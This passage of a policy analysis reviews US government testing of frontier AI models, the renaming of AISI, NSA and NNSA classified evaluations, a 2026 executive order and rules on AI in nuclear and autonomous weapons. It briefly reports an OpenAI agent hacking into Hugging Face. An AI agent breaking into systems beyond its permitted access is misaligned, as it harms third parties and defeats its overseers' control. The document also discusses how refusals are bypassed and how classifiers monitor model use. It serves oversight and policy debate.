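The yearly report to the president, sent through the national security adviser, was supposed to include the judgment missing from the public documents. AISI had to summarize its findings, state whether it had thought any remedies necessary and whether they had worked, and assess whether its testing methods were good enough. The memorandum did not require a public version, so the lack of one would not show that AISI had missed the deadline. But without one, nobody outside the government can compare what AISI told the president about Claude or o1 with what it told the public.

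### From AISI to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, before the first report was due, Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that the institute would be renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). AISI's tests and guidelines had been voluntary, so it is unclear whether any of its standards had limited innovators.

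CAISI kept much of the role that the memorandum, which stayed in force for another year, had given AISI. It was still the industry's primary contact for testing, made voluntary agreements with developers, and led unclassified evaluations of abilities that might threaten national security.

Under its new mission, CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick's statement left out system autonomy, which the memorandum had listed beside those three, along with civil rights and privacy. "Such as" allows for other risks, and testers can demonstrate a model's ability to act on its own about as well as its ability to hack. But an official with a small budget would probably start with the named risks.

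Lutnick also assigned CAISI to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries and to look for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in the adversaries' models. The office, which also looked for faults in American models, would oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

The institute gained access to more companies' models after it was renamed CAISI. On 5 May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of companies with such agreements from two to at least five. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

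The May agreements allow testing before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that developers may give the government versions of a model with safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers measure the model's underlying ability directly. They learn little about a model's knowledge of viruses if it refuses to discuss them, and the 2024 tests had shown how easily a determined user could get past a refusal.

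### The center in late 2026

The center had more models to test in 2026 but was poorly equipped to test them. In April the administration hired a director and fired that person within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The head of NIST then took over the center and was still running both in November. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

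The center has also stopped publishing its research. On 10 June, five days after Trump rescinded the memorandum, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed an account from several people familiar with the matter that the administration had ordered the center to stop issuing public reports on what leading models can do. In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing.

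Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed account of which model is best at finding software flaws helps people who want to exploit them. The British institute had withheld its biology results in 2024. But the center can't order companies to act, and publishing a bad result was one of the few ways it could pressure a developer. Without the reports, outsiders can't tell whether the tests are any good.

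The White House finalized its own voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the framework documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

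By late October CAISI had been given its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and on 29 September he signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA web page updated since then, gives the order as the reason for changes in that agency's wording.

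Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political aides could soften or bury findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center influence and money. The memorandum had already directed AISI's findings to the White House, but AISI could also publish its results, so readers could have noticed if a public report omitted something awkward. Readers lost that check when publication stopped.

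OpenAI has called for more money and support for the center. On 25 June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without such a law, a commerce secretary can change the center's name and mission with a press release, as Lutnick did in 2025.

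## Classified testing by the NSA and the Department of Energy

AISI's tests were unclassified, which limited what they could reveal. If a chatbot explains how to shape the explosives inside an atomic bomb, an ordinary physicist can judge whether the explanation is plausible, but only someone who has worked on real bombs can judge whether it is right. That person can't discuss the answer, or even some of the questions, outside a secure building. Subsections 3.3(f) and (g) of the memorandum therefore assigned the classified tests to agencies that already held the secrets.

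Developers have run into the same limit. In February 2025 OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 on nuclear and radiological weapons, using questions written by an MIT nuclear engineer and no classified material. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* concludes that the model could not meaningfully help anyone build such a weapon. But OpenAI said that it could not assess some steps, and that a full evaluation would need the Energy Department's help.

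The benefit of classified testing is less obvious for hacking, since anyone can set up a practice network. But the NSA breaks into well-defended foreign computers as part of its job, so it can judge better than most testers whether a model's attack would work on a real target.

### What the agencies had to do

The White House text set these deadlines:

| Due | Task | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | Be able to test quickly, in secret, how far a model could speed up cyberattacks | NSA |
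| 21 February 2025 | Be able to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks | Energy Department |
| 22 April 2025 | Complete a first nuclear evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model | Energy Department |
| 22 May 2025 | Write a roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests | Energy, Homeland Security, AISI |
| 21 July 2025 | Send the president the first yearly assessment of nuclear risks | Energy Department |
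| 21 July 2025 | Start a pilot project with facilities for classified chemical and biological tests | Energy Department |

The NSA's AI Security Center had to measure how much an AI system could accelerate hacking "if misused". This covered people using a model to attack computers, but not a model hacking on its own.

The nuclear task went mainly to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The memorandum described this task in more detail but required the NNSA only to "seek to develop" the capability. The capability had to include computers that could handle both classified and unclassified data, automated tests that staff would keep up to date, and a way for human experts to question a model themselves.

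The NNSA also had to work out how to move a company's model onto those computers quickly and legally. Each side had good reason to worry about what the other would see, because a frontier model's weights are among its owner's most valuable secrets and the NNSA's test questions are among the government's.

The NNSA had to test a model in its original state and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning (extra training on a narrow subject). A foreign weapons program that stole a model could fine-tune it, so testing only the commercial version might understate the danger.

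The 30-day rule bound only the government, so the company could release its model without waiting for the result. The 30 days began only when the NNSA had the model at the right level of classification, so months of negotiation beforehand didn't count. On a narrow reading, the order required only one evaluation of one model.

In its yearly assessment, the Energy Department had to say whether any problem needed correcting, and to consider in particular the disclosure of "restricted data", the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The government interprets that category to include facts that someone works out without access to any secret document. A model trained only on public text might therefore produce restricted data by combining information from that text.

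Testing for chemical and biological weapons risks was at an earlier stage. The agencies had to write a plan for classified tests, including safeguards to keep other countries from mistaking the tests for weapons development. The United States openly maintains nuclear weapons, but it has joined treaties that ban chemical and biological ones. If government scientists tested whether a model could design a deadlier virus, the experiment might look to other countries like a treaty violation.

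Subsection 3.3(g) also gave agencies developing AI for biology and chemistry until 21 June 2025 to support work on better tools for screening orders of custom-made DNA, among other measures. Screening doesn't depend on the model's behavior, because it can stop a dangerous order wherever the customer got the idea.

### What they built

The first visible result was the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which AISI set up on 20 November 2024, four weeks after the signing. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the group put into practice the approach the memorandum had ordered. AISI chaired the taskforce, and the other members came from the Pentagon (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to develop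 new tests together and to attack models in joint exercises.

The group survived the change of president, and by May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies. This is evidence of continued interest, but it doesn't show how many models the group has tested or what it found.

The NNSA's best-documented work with a developer began before the memorandum. In April 2024 its experts began trying to get nuclear weapons information out of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and they later did the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot program was due to run through February 2025, the month of the NNSA's first deadline. Anthropic did not disclose what the testers found.

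The partnership did lead to a safeguard that the public knows more about. After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons rather than, say, power stations or medicine. The agency wrote the list at a level of secrecy low enough to share with the company. Anthropic then built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless much as a spam filter sorts email.

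Anthropic and the NNSA tested the filter on invented prompts because Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations and the NNSA couldn't share all its secrets. They used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The filter caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

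Those three percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, so only about 80 were harmless. Raising no false alarms on 80 prompts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of 3% or 4%. In real use, almost every conversation about nuclear matters is innocent, so even a rate that low could produce many more false alarms than correct ones.

Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the filter on a share of real conversations. During a period of tension in the Middle East, the filter flagged some users who were only discussing the news. A second program, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these conversations as harmless. The filter also caught members of Anthropic's testing team, who had been sending Claude alarming prompts without knowing the filter was running.

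OpenAI also worked with the NNSA's laboratories. Los Alamos National Laboratory had worked with the company on AI safety and on assessing the reasoning of o1. By 28 August 2025, the laboratory was running OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network, according to the NNSA (2025). Scientists there use the models for research, not to test how dangerous they are. Still, the project shows that a developer and the NNSA could get a commercial model onto a classified machine, one of the practical problems the memorandum had told the agency to solve.

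The NSA's progress is harder to follow. Its specialists had helped AISI test o1 in late 2024. By October 2026 the agency had a "Super Intelligence Security Center", presumably the AI Security Center under a new name. The center joined AISI's successor and other agencies in publishing advice on handling AI incidents (NSA, 2026). The memorandum did not require the NSA to publish its test results, and the chemical and biological roadmap was to go to the national security adviser, so the agencies could have met both deadlines without outsiders knowing.

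### The executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of flaws, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Officials now had to decide who should examine such models, and spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

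Trump settled much of the argument in the NSA's favor on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409. Under section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the process works as follows:

1. The NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop classified benchmarks of a model's hacking ability and set a threshold.
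2. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model crosses the threshold. If it does, it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. A power company, for example, might get the model early so that it can find and repair the weak points in its own systems.

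The 30 days end when a model is released to trusted partners, which can happen before its public release, so the government could have the model for considerably longer than a month before ordinary customers do. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

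Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or permit for new models. A developer can refuse access, but it can't stop the NSA from judging its model. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, complained that the agency decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not learn how its model did.

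### How the order's scope compares

The memorandum had called for tests of cyber, nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological risks, and of a model's ability to act on its own. The June order's benchmarks measure only cyber ability. A model that could guide someone through making nerve gas but was mediocre at hacking would stay below the threshold. The order did not cancel the wider tests, but Trump rescinded the memorandum three days later. Its replacement, NSPM-11, has its own testing orders.

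Trump's June order went further on hacking than Biden's memorandum. The memorandum directed the NSA to develop the ability to test models, but did not specify what score should raise concern or what should happen next. The order required a threshold, named the official who applies it, and tied the result to a plan for giving defenders access to the model first.

He also put the NSA, a spy agency, ahead of NIST, a standards agency. The argument for this, as for classified testing in general, is that the NSA knows more about serious hacking than NIST does. But the law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers may be unable to tell in advance whether a model will meet secret criteria, and that the public can't comment on them. Foreign companies may also hesitate to give a model to an American intelligence agency.

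The NSA also wants to use these models itself. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, as quoted in Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency was already trying out Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. An agency that wants a powerful hacking tool for itself has less reason than a civilian tester to recommend weakening the tool, though it may still judge the danger honestly, and its experience with the tool should help.

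### The framework in late 2026

The officials finished the voluntary framework by the order's deadline of 1 August, a White House official told Semafor (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). The administration then showed it to selected companies but didn't let them scan or photograph it, so they had to work from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

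Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes mostly from people briefed at those meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They said that a covered model must have "state-of-the-art" abilities and pose national security risks, but that the framework defines neither phrase clearly. During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Several offices take part, and officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the finished product.

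Testing a nearly finished version gives results that are more relevant to what customers will get. AISI's o1 test was weak in this respect. However, a company at that stage has already spent its money and probably set a release date, so acting on a bad result is more expensive.

The framework excludes open models, although the memorandum had directed the NNSA to prepare to test them alongside companies' private ones. The government can download an open model without anyone's permission, but only after release. By then everyone else can download it too, and the developer can't take the copies back. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open model than for one that a company can switch off.

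A review before release also does not address harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it. The framework has no procedure for reporting such incidents publicly. This omission drew attention after an OpenAI agent hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

A coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish the secret framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that the big companies benefit because only they have read it. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected to keeping the criteria and the names of the trusted partners secret. Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, but not the definition of a covered model or the rules for choosing partners.

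The administration still had not released the text by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Kosiba had declined in August to say which companies were participating or whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model. Outsiders therefore had little evidence of how the framework was working.

### Voluntary or mandatory testing

Critics disagree about whether the government has too little power over new models or too much. It has little formal power, because a developer can withhold a covered model from the government until launch day and the order sets no penalty for doing so.

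Events in June 2026 give reason to doubt that the order works as written. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and Anthropic withdrew both from public access. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The administration approved a wide release of GPT-5.6 on 8 July and later lifted the restrictions on Anthropic's models.

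The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues from these events that the framework is voluntary in name only. The center is a liberal advocacy group critical of Trump, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate. But the center's main inference is fair, because a company that has just watched the government force a rival's product off the market will think hard before refusing a request.

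If so, the United States has a form of compulsion without the usual protections. The center wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, subject to public disclosure and court review. That power would be stronger than anything in the memorandum's testing provisions and more predictable than export controls imposed at short notice.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed broader legislation in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants the law to require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His proposal would cover the period before a model is finished, which the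 memorandum's tests and Trump's order largely miss.

According to Axios, Trump adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's established companies have shaped the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than a start-up can, and a company that asks for regulation of its own industry deserves some suspicion.

The present system is not open to newcomers either, which weakens the charge. Large companies read the framework in August while smaller ones had to guess at its contents, and the officials who apply it can choose which partners get a model early. Amodei's proposal is aimed at frontier laboratories, so its effect on start-ups would depend on where Congress set the threshold. Anthropic's interest in the outcome also doesn't settle whether a developer should be free to refuse a test for weapons-related abilities.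 That depends on how much harm an untested model could do, and much of the evidence is classified.

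## Human control of nuclear and autonomous weapons

The Framework set rules for agencies' own use of AI, including in weapons. It banned one use of AI in decisions about nuclear war. It left autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets by themselves, to an older Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09.

### The nuclear clause

The ban is the last item in a list of prohibited uses in the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. It barred covered agencies from using AI "with the intent or purpose to" remove a human "in the loop" from "actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on whether "to initiate or terminate nuclear weapons employment".

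The clause barred a system that would launch missiles by itself when sensors reported an attack. It also barred the Pentagon from replacing with AI all the officers who check that a launch order is genuine, since that check is critical to executing the president's decision. Breaking Defense called the clause a reaffirmation of longstanding US policy.

The other cases are harder because "intent or purpose" makes the ban depend on an agency's aim rather than the result. Suppose the Air Force installed software to save a warning officer time, and after two years of correct alerts she approved whatever it displayed. Nobody would have intended to remove her from the decision, so the Air Force could say it had complied.

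"Remove" implies that a person already does the job, so the word fits badly with a new task that software has performed from the start. "A human" is singular, so the wording, read literally, would have let the Pentagon replace one of two officers.

The word "informing" extends the ban from the launch to the warnings and advice that come before it, when a president might have only minutes to decide. But the Framework did not define "critical".

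Satellites that detect the heat of missile launches also pick up wildfires and sunlight on clouds. If AI ranks the signals and an officer can see all of them, a human is in the loop on any reading of the text. If the AI deletes the signals it classes as harmless, the officer sees only the rest, and the text supports two readings. On a strict reading, software has taken over a critical action, the choice of what to discard. On a lenient reading, a human is still in the loop because an officer checks every warning before it goes to the president.

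Even on the lenient reading, the filter would probably have counted as a high-impact use. The Pentagon would then have had to train officers not to rely on it too much, unless an official waived the requirement.

The clause also covered decisions to stop using nuclear weapons. The drafters gave no reason, but software that could call off a strike on its own would also take a decision away from the president. "Employment" means use, so the ban did not extend to designing warheads or, arguably, to choosing targets for war plans in peacetime. Because the drafters had exempted the Executive Office of the President, a White House aide could have used a chatbot to summarize the president's options during an attack.

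### Other nuclear commitments and the repeal

Most of the wording came from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy. The Pentagon promised in that review to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for the same critical actions. The Framework instead banned trying to remove the human, which is weaker because a person can drop out of a process without anyone intending it.

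On 16 November 2024, three weeks after signing the memorandum, Biden met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Lima, and the two affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Their statement does not cover the warnings that would inform such a decision. It is a political understanding, with no inspections to check whether either country is keeping to it.

Congress addressed the subject in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, part of a series of annual laws that set much of the Pentagon's policy. Biden signed it in December 2024. In it, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The provision is a statement of policy, so it does not specify which systems are illegal or the consequences for an official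 who built one.

Trump's June 2026 order, NSPM-11, affected these commitments differently. It rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the Framework, since officials wrote it to carry out section 4.2 of the memorandum. The nuclear clause therefore lapsed on 5 June 2026. The public text of NSPM-11 has no equivalent, but its classified annex or a new policy on AI in national security systems, both due by 3 September, might contain one.

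The 2025 act remains in force because a president can't repeal a law by memorandum. The posture review and the understanding with Xi also formally stand, since neither depended on the memorandum, but Trump can replace the review and abandon the understanding at any time.

The repeal removed the only one of the four commitments that directly banned agencies from doing something, but it did not give software control of nuclear launches.

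### Directive 3000.09

The Framework dealt with autonomous weapons in one sentence, just after its list of high-impact uses. It placed AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 "and successor or related policies". The Framework does not explain why, but the most likely reason is that the Pentagon already had this directive, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, and a second set of rules might have contradicted it. Because the sentence included successor policies, whatever the Pentagon wrote next would also apply without a change to the Framework.

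The carve-out was partial. The Framework directed the military to follow a political declaration on responsible military AI that the United States had announced in November 2023. It also restricted the use of AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that the directive mainly distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon can attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Operator-supervised weapons fall between the two, since they can act alone while a person watches and can step in.

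The same machine can belong to more than one category. The weapons company Anduril makes a drone called the Altius that can find, track and attack a target by itself. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to attack. The drone is semi-autonomous partly because of this operating procedure, so changing the procedure could make it autonomous.

The directive requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a person must determine that the weapon will be used with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. Operators must be trained in what the weapon can and can't do in realistic conditions, and a trained person must be able to readily understand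 its controls. The Pentagon must also test the hardware and software.

Nobody has to approve each shot. The captain of a warship under missile attack might switch its defenses to automatic because no sailor could aim fast enough. She would exercise her judgment by deciding that the threat was real, that no airliner was nearby and that she could trust the system for the next ten minutes. Switching to automatic might be reckless over a city.

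According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the standard was vague because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. This vagueness makes it very hard to say in advance what would violate the standard. Other governments have not settled on a standard either. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that delegations were still sharply divided at UN talks in Geneva in March 2026.

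The directive permits autonomous weapons, but an office that wants to develop one must go through a demanding senior review or qualify for an exemption, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which appeared before the 2023 revision. Cyber weapons, for example, were exempt. Michael Horowitz, who led the revision at the Pentagon, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

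Officials review a weapon once before formal development and again before the military fields it. Breaking Defense pointed out that the deputy secretary of defense may waive one or both reviews in cases of "urgent military need". Missile and air defenses that can fire under computer control are already in service.

The public can't tell how strict the reviews are. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss the review process for any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as still "largely unforthcoming" about the process in June 2026. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but also no Pentagon statement ruling it out.

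### The order to update the directive

Section 3(a) of NSPM-11 gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive. He must also have it reviewed every year. The update was supposed to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. NSPM-11 does not mention "human judgment", so Hegseth could keep the phrase in the directive, define it or drop it.

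Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent Hegseth six questions and asked for answers by 26 June. He asked how the new text would keep autonomous weapons from killing American troops (Office of Sen. Gallego, 2026). He also asked whether the Pentagon had considered that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident to turn allies against hosting US forces.

Gallego had received no reply when he spoke to the Washington news site NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. He feared that taking people out of the decision would make it easier to kill, and so easier to go to war. Horowitz was less worried. He said he and his colleagues had written the 2023 text to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons.

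A Just Security article argued for clearer definitions instead of a new approach. In one of its examples, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones search for individual tanks, it is unclear whether a person has selected the targets, and so whether the weapon is semi-autonomous. The directive is also unclear about AI agents that plan an attack but don't fire anything.

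There was no public sign of an updated directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, though Hegseth may have issued one without announcing it. Under the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024, he must notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so some members of Congress may know more than the public does. If he has not changed it, the 2023 text still applies.

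The Pentagon has been preparing to use many more of these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is supposed to begin operating by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November in which the command's planners promised to propose a commander by 7 January. They wrote that Hegseth could delegate powers he already had if Congress did not pass the legislation they wanted. The command's mission is to build unmanned forces quickly and cheaply, which gives the Pentagon a stronger reason to keep its reviews short. Many unmanned weapons, however, have a remote pilot and aren't autonomous.

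### Draft provisions in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11. It would write the directive's review process and its standard of human judgment into law. As Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports, the committee also wanted weapons that:

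- let human operators supervise them, and intervene or shut them down;
- have fail-safes that allow manual control;
- give operators enough data to monitor them;
- keep records of how they selected their targets.

The Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Its operational test office would test the weapons against enemies who adapt, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

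The list explains more than the directive does, but NOTUS noted that the draft doesn't describe what human judgment would look like. The design rules cover what a machine must allow a person to do, but not how much time or information the person needs. The draft also requires that people keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) traces this language to Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. The requirement helps settle who is responsible for a wrongful strike, but that officer might have had no real chance to prevent it.

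Qualifying language could weaken such rules further. A separate Senate bill with similar design requirements applies them only "to the maximum extent practicable".

The committee's draft would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Unlike the Framework, it would not require proof of an agency's intent, and a president could not cancel the ban alone. But the ban covers only that decision, while the Framework also covered the warnings and advice that inform the president and the decision to stop using nuclear weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had proposed on 2 June to ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons, but the committee left that ban out.

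The House Armed Services Committee's version tells the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but it is less specific and leaves more of the answers to the department. The full House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to POGO, a group that monitors government spending and conduct. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that a Senate vote on 14 July to move toward debating the committee's draft failed, with 50 in favor and 46 against. Such votes need 60 in favor to succeed.

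In September POGO expected negotiators from the two chambers to begin merging the House bill with the Senate committee's draft. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the two texts in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. If Congress does not pass a final act before its term ends in early January 2027, the provisions will lapse and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

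### The dispute over the carve-out

The Framework classified the use of AI to help decide asylum claims as high-impact, which brought all the usual safeguards, but it added almost nothing to the Pentagon's own rules for weapons that select human targets. Breaking Defense observed at the time that the Framework put no significant new limits on the weapons that most concerned arms control activists.

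Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that fully autonomous weapons would put civilians in grave danger, and says that a January 2026 Pentagon memo "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgment. The second claim probably overstates the change, since Liang described the requirement as still part of the directive that summer. But the requirement is easy to remove, because Hegseth can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

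Autonomous weapons are also regulated. The directive requires testing, training and, in most cases, approval by senior officials, which is more than the Framework required for many high-impact uses. A stronger complaint than a lack of rules is that the Pentagon writes the rules, grants the exceptions and won't discuss individual cases. Pressure for outside rules has continued. The Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called in October for robust limits in the final defense act. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, acknowledged the senators' efforts but found important gaps in the protection of civilians.

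A Pentagon official told NOTUS in June that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that Directive 3000.09 maintains this. The official added that the operator and the chain of command, rather than the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully.

The claim about the directive seems to conflict with its text. CSIS pointed out before the 2023 revision that the directive did not require a "human in the loop" and that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy. The revision left the core of the directive unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can attack without further human intervention. The official may have been describing current practice, which would be reassuring, but commanders can change a practice more easily than a rule.

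Because the carve-out left the rules for autonomous weapons in a Pentagon directive, they outlasted the Framework, which the carve-out's critics had little reason to expect. The Framework's rules for software that helps people choose targets ended with it. According to NOTUS, the directive does not set testing rules for this newer use of AI.

According to NOTUS, Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US war with Iran. Early in the war, American forces also hit a girls' school that their records listed as a military site, reportedly because the data were out of date. People working from the same records could have made the same mistake, so the strike does not show that AI was at fault. But 1,000 attacks in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. Even if a person approved each one, the value of that approval would depend on how many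 people shared the work and whether they had time to check the records.

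## The rules for agencies' own high-risk uses of AI

Most of the AI in defense and intelligence agencies sorts people, documents and signals, and officials act on the results. Most of the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* concerned this kind of software rather than weapons. The framework's bans took effect immediately. Agencies had until 22 April 2025, 180 days after the signing, to start applying its safeguards to new and existing systems.

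### Three classes of use

The Framework banned some uses of AI outright, set conditions on "high-impact" uses, and added protections where a use affected federal personnel. Under the bans, covered agencies could not use AI "with the intent or purpose to":

- profile, target or track people based solely on their exercise of protected rights, such as free speech;
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
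- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their ethnicity, sex, religion or similar traits;
- detect a person's emotions, except for a lawful and justified reason;
- infer a person's religion, race, politics or similar traits from biometric data alone, such as a face scan;
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained overseers;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
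- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without a clear warning;
- remove a human from critical steps in a decision about nuclear weapons.

A use was high-impact if the AI's output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks, for example to national security, human rights, privacy or safety. A use had to meet both parts of this test. Software that picks the cheapest route for a delivery truck may be the only basis for the decision, but the decision carries little risk. The risks are much greater when an analyst uses a translation program on a terrorism suspect's phone calls, but if she also has an informant's account, she could say that the translation wasn't a principal basis for what she did.

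The drafters reduced the room for such arguments by listing activities that counted as high-impact by default. For these, it was enough that the AI "controls or significantly influences" the outcome, which is a lower bar. The list included:

- tracking people in real time by biometrics alone, for military or police action;
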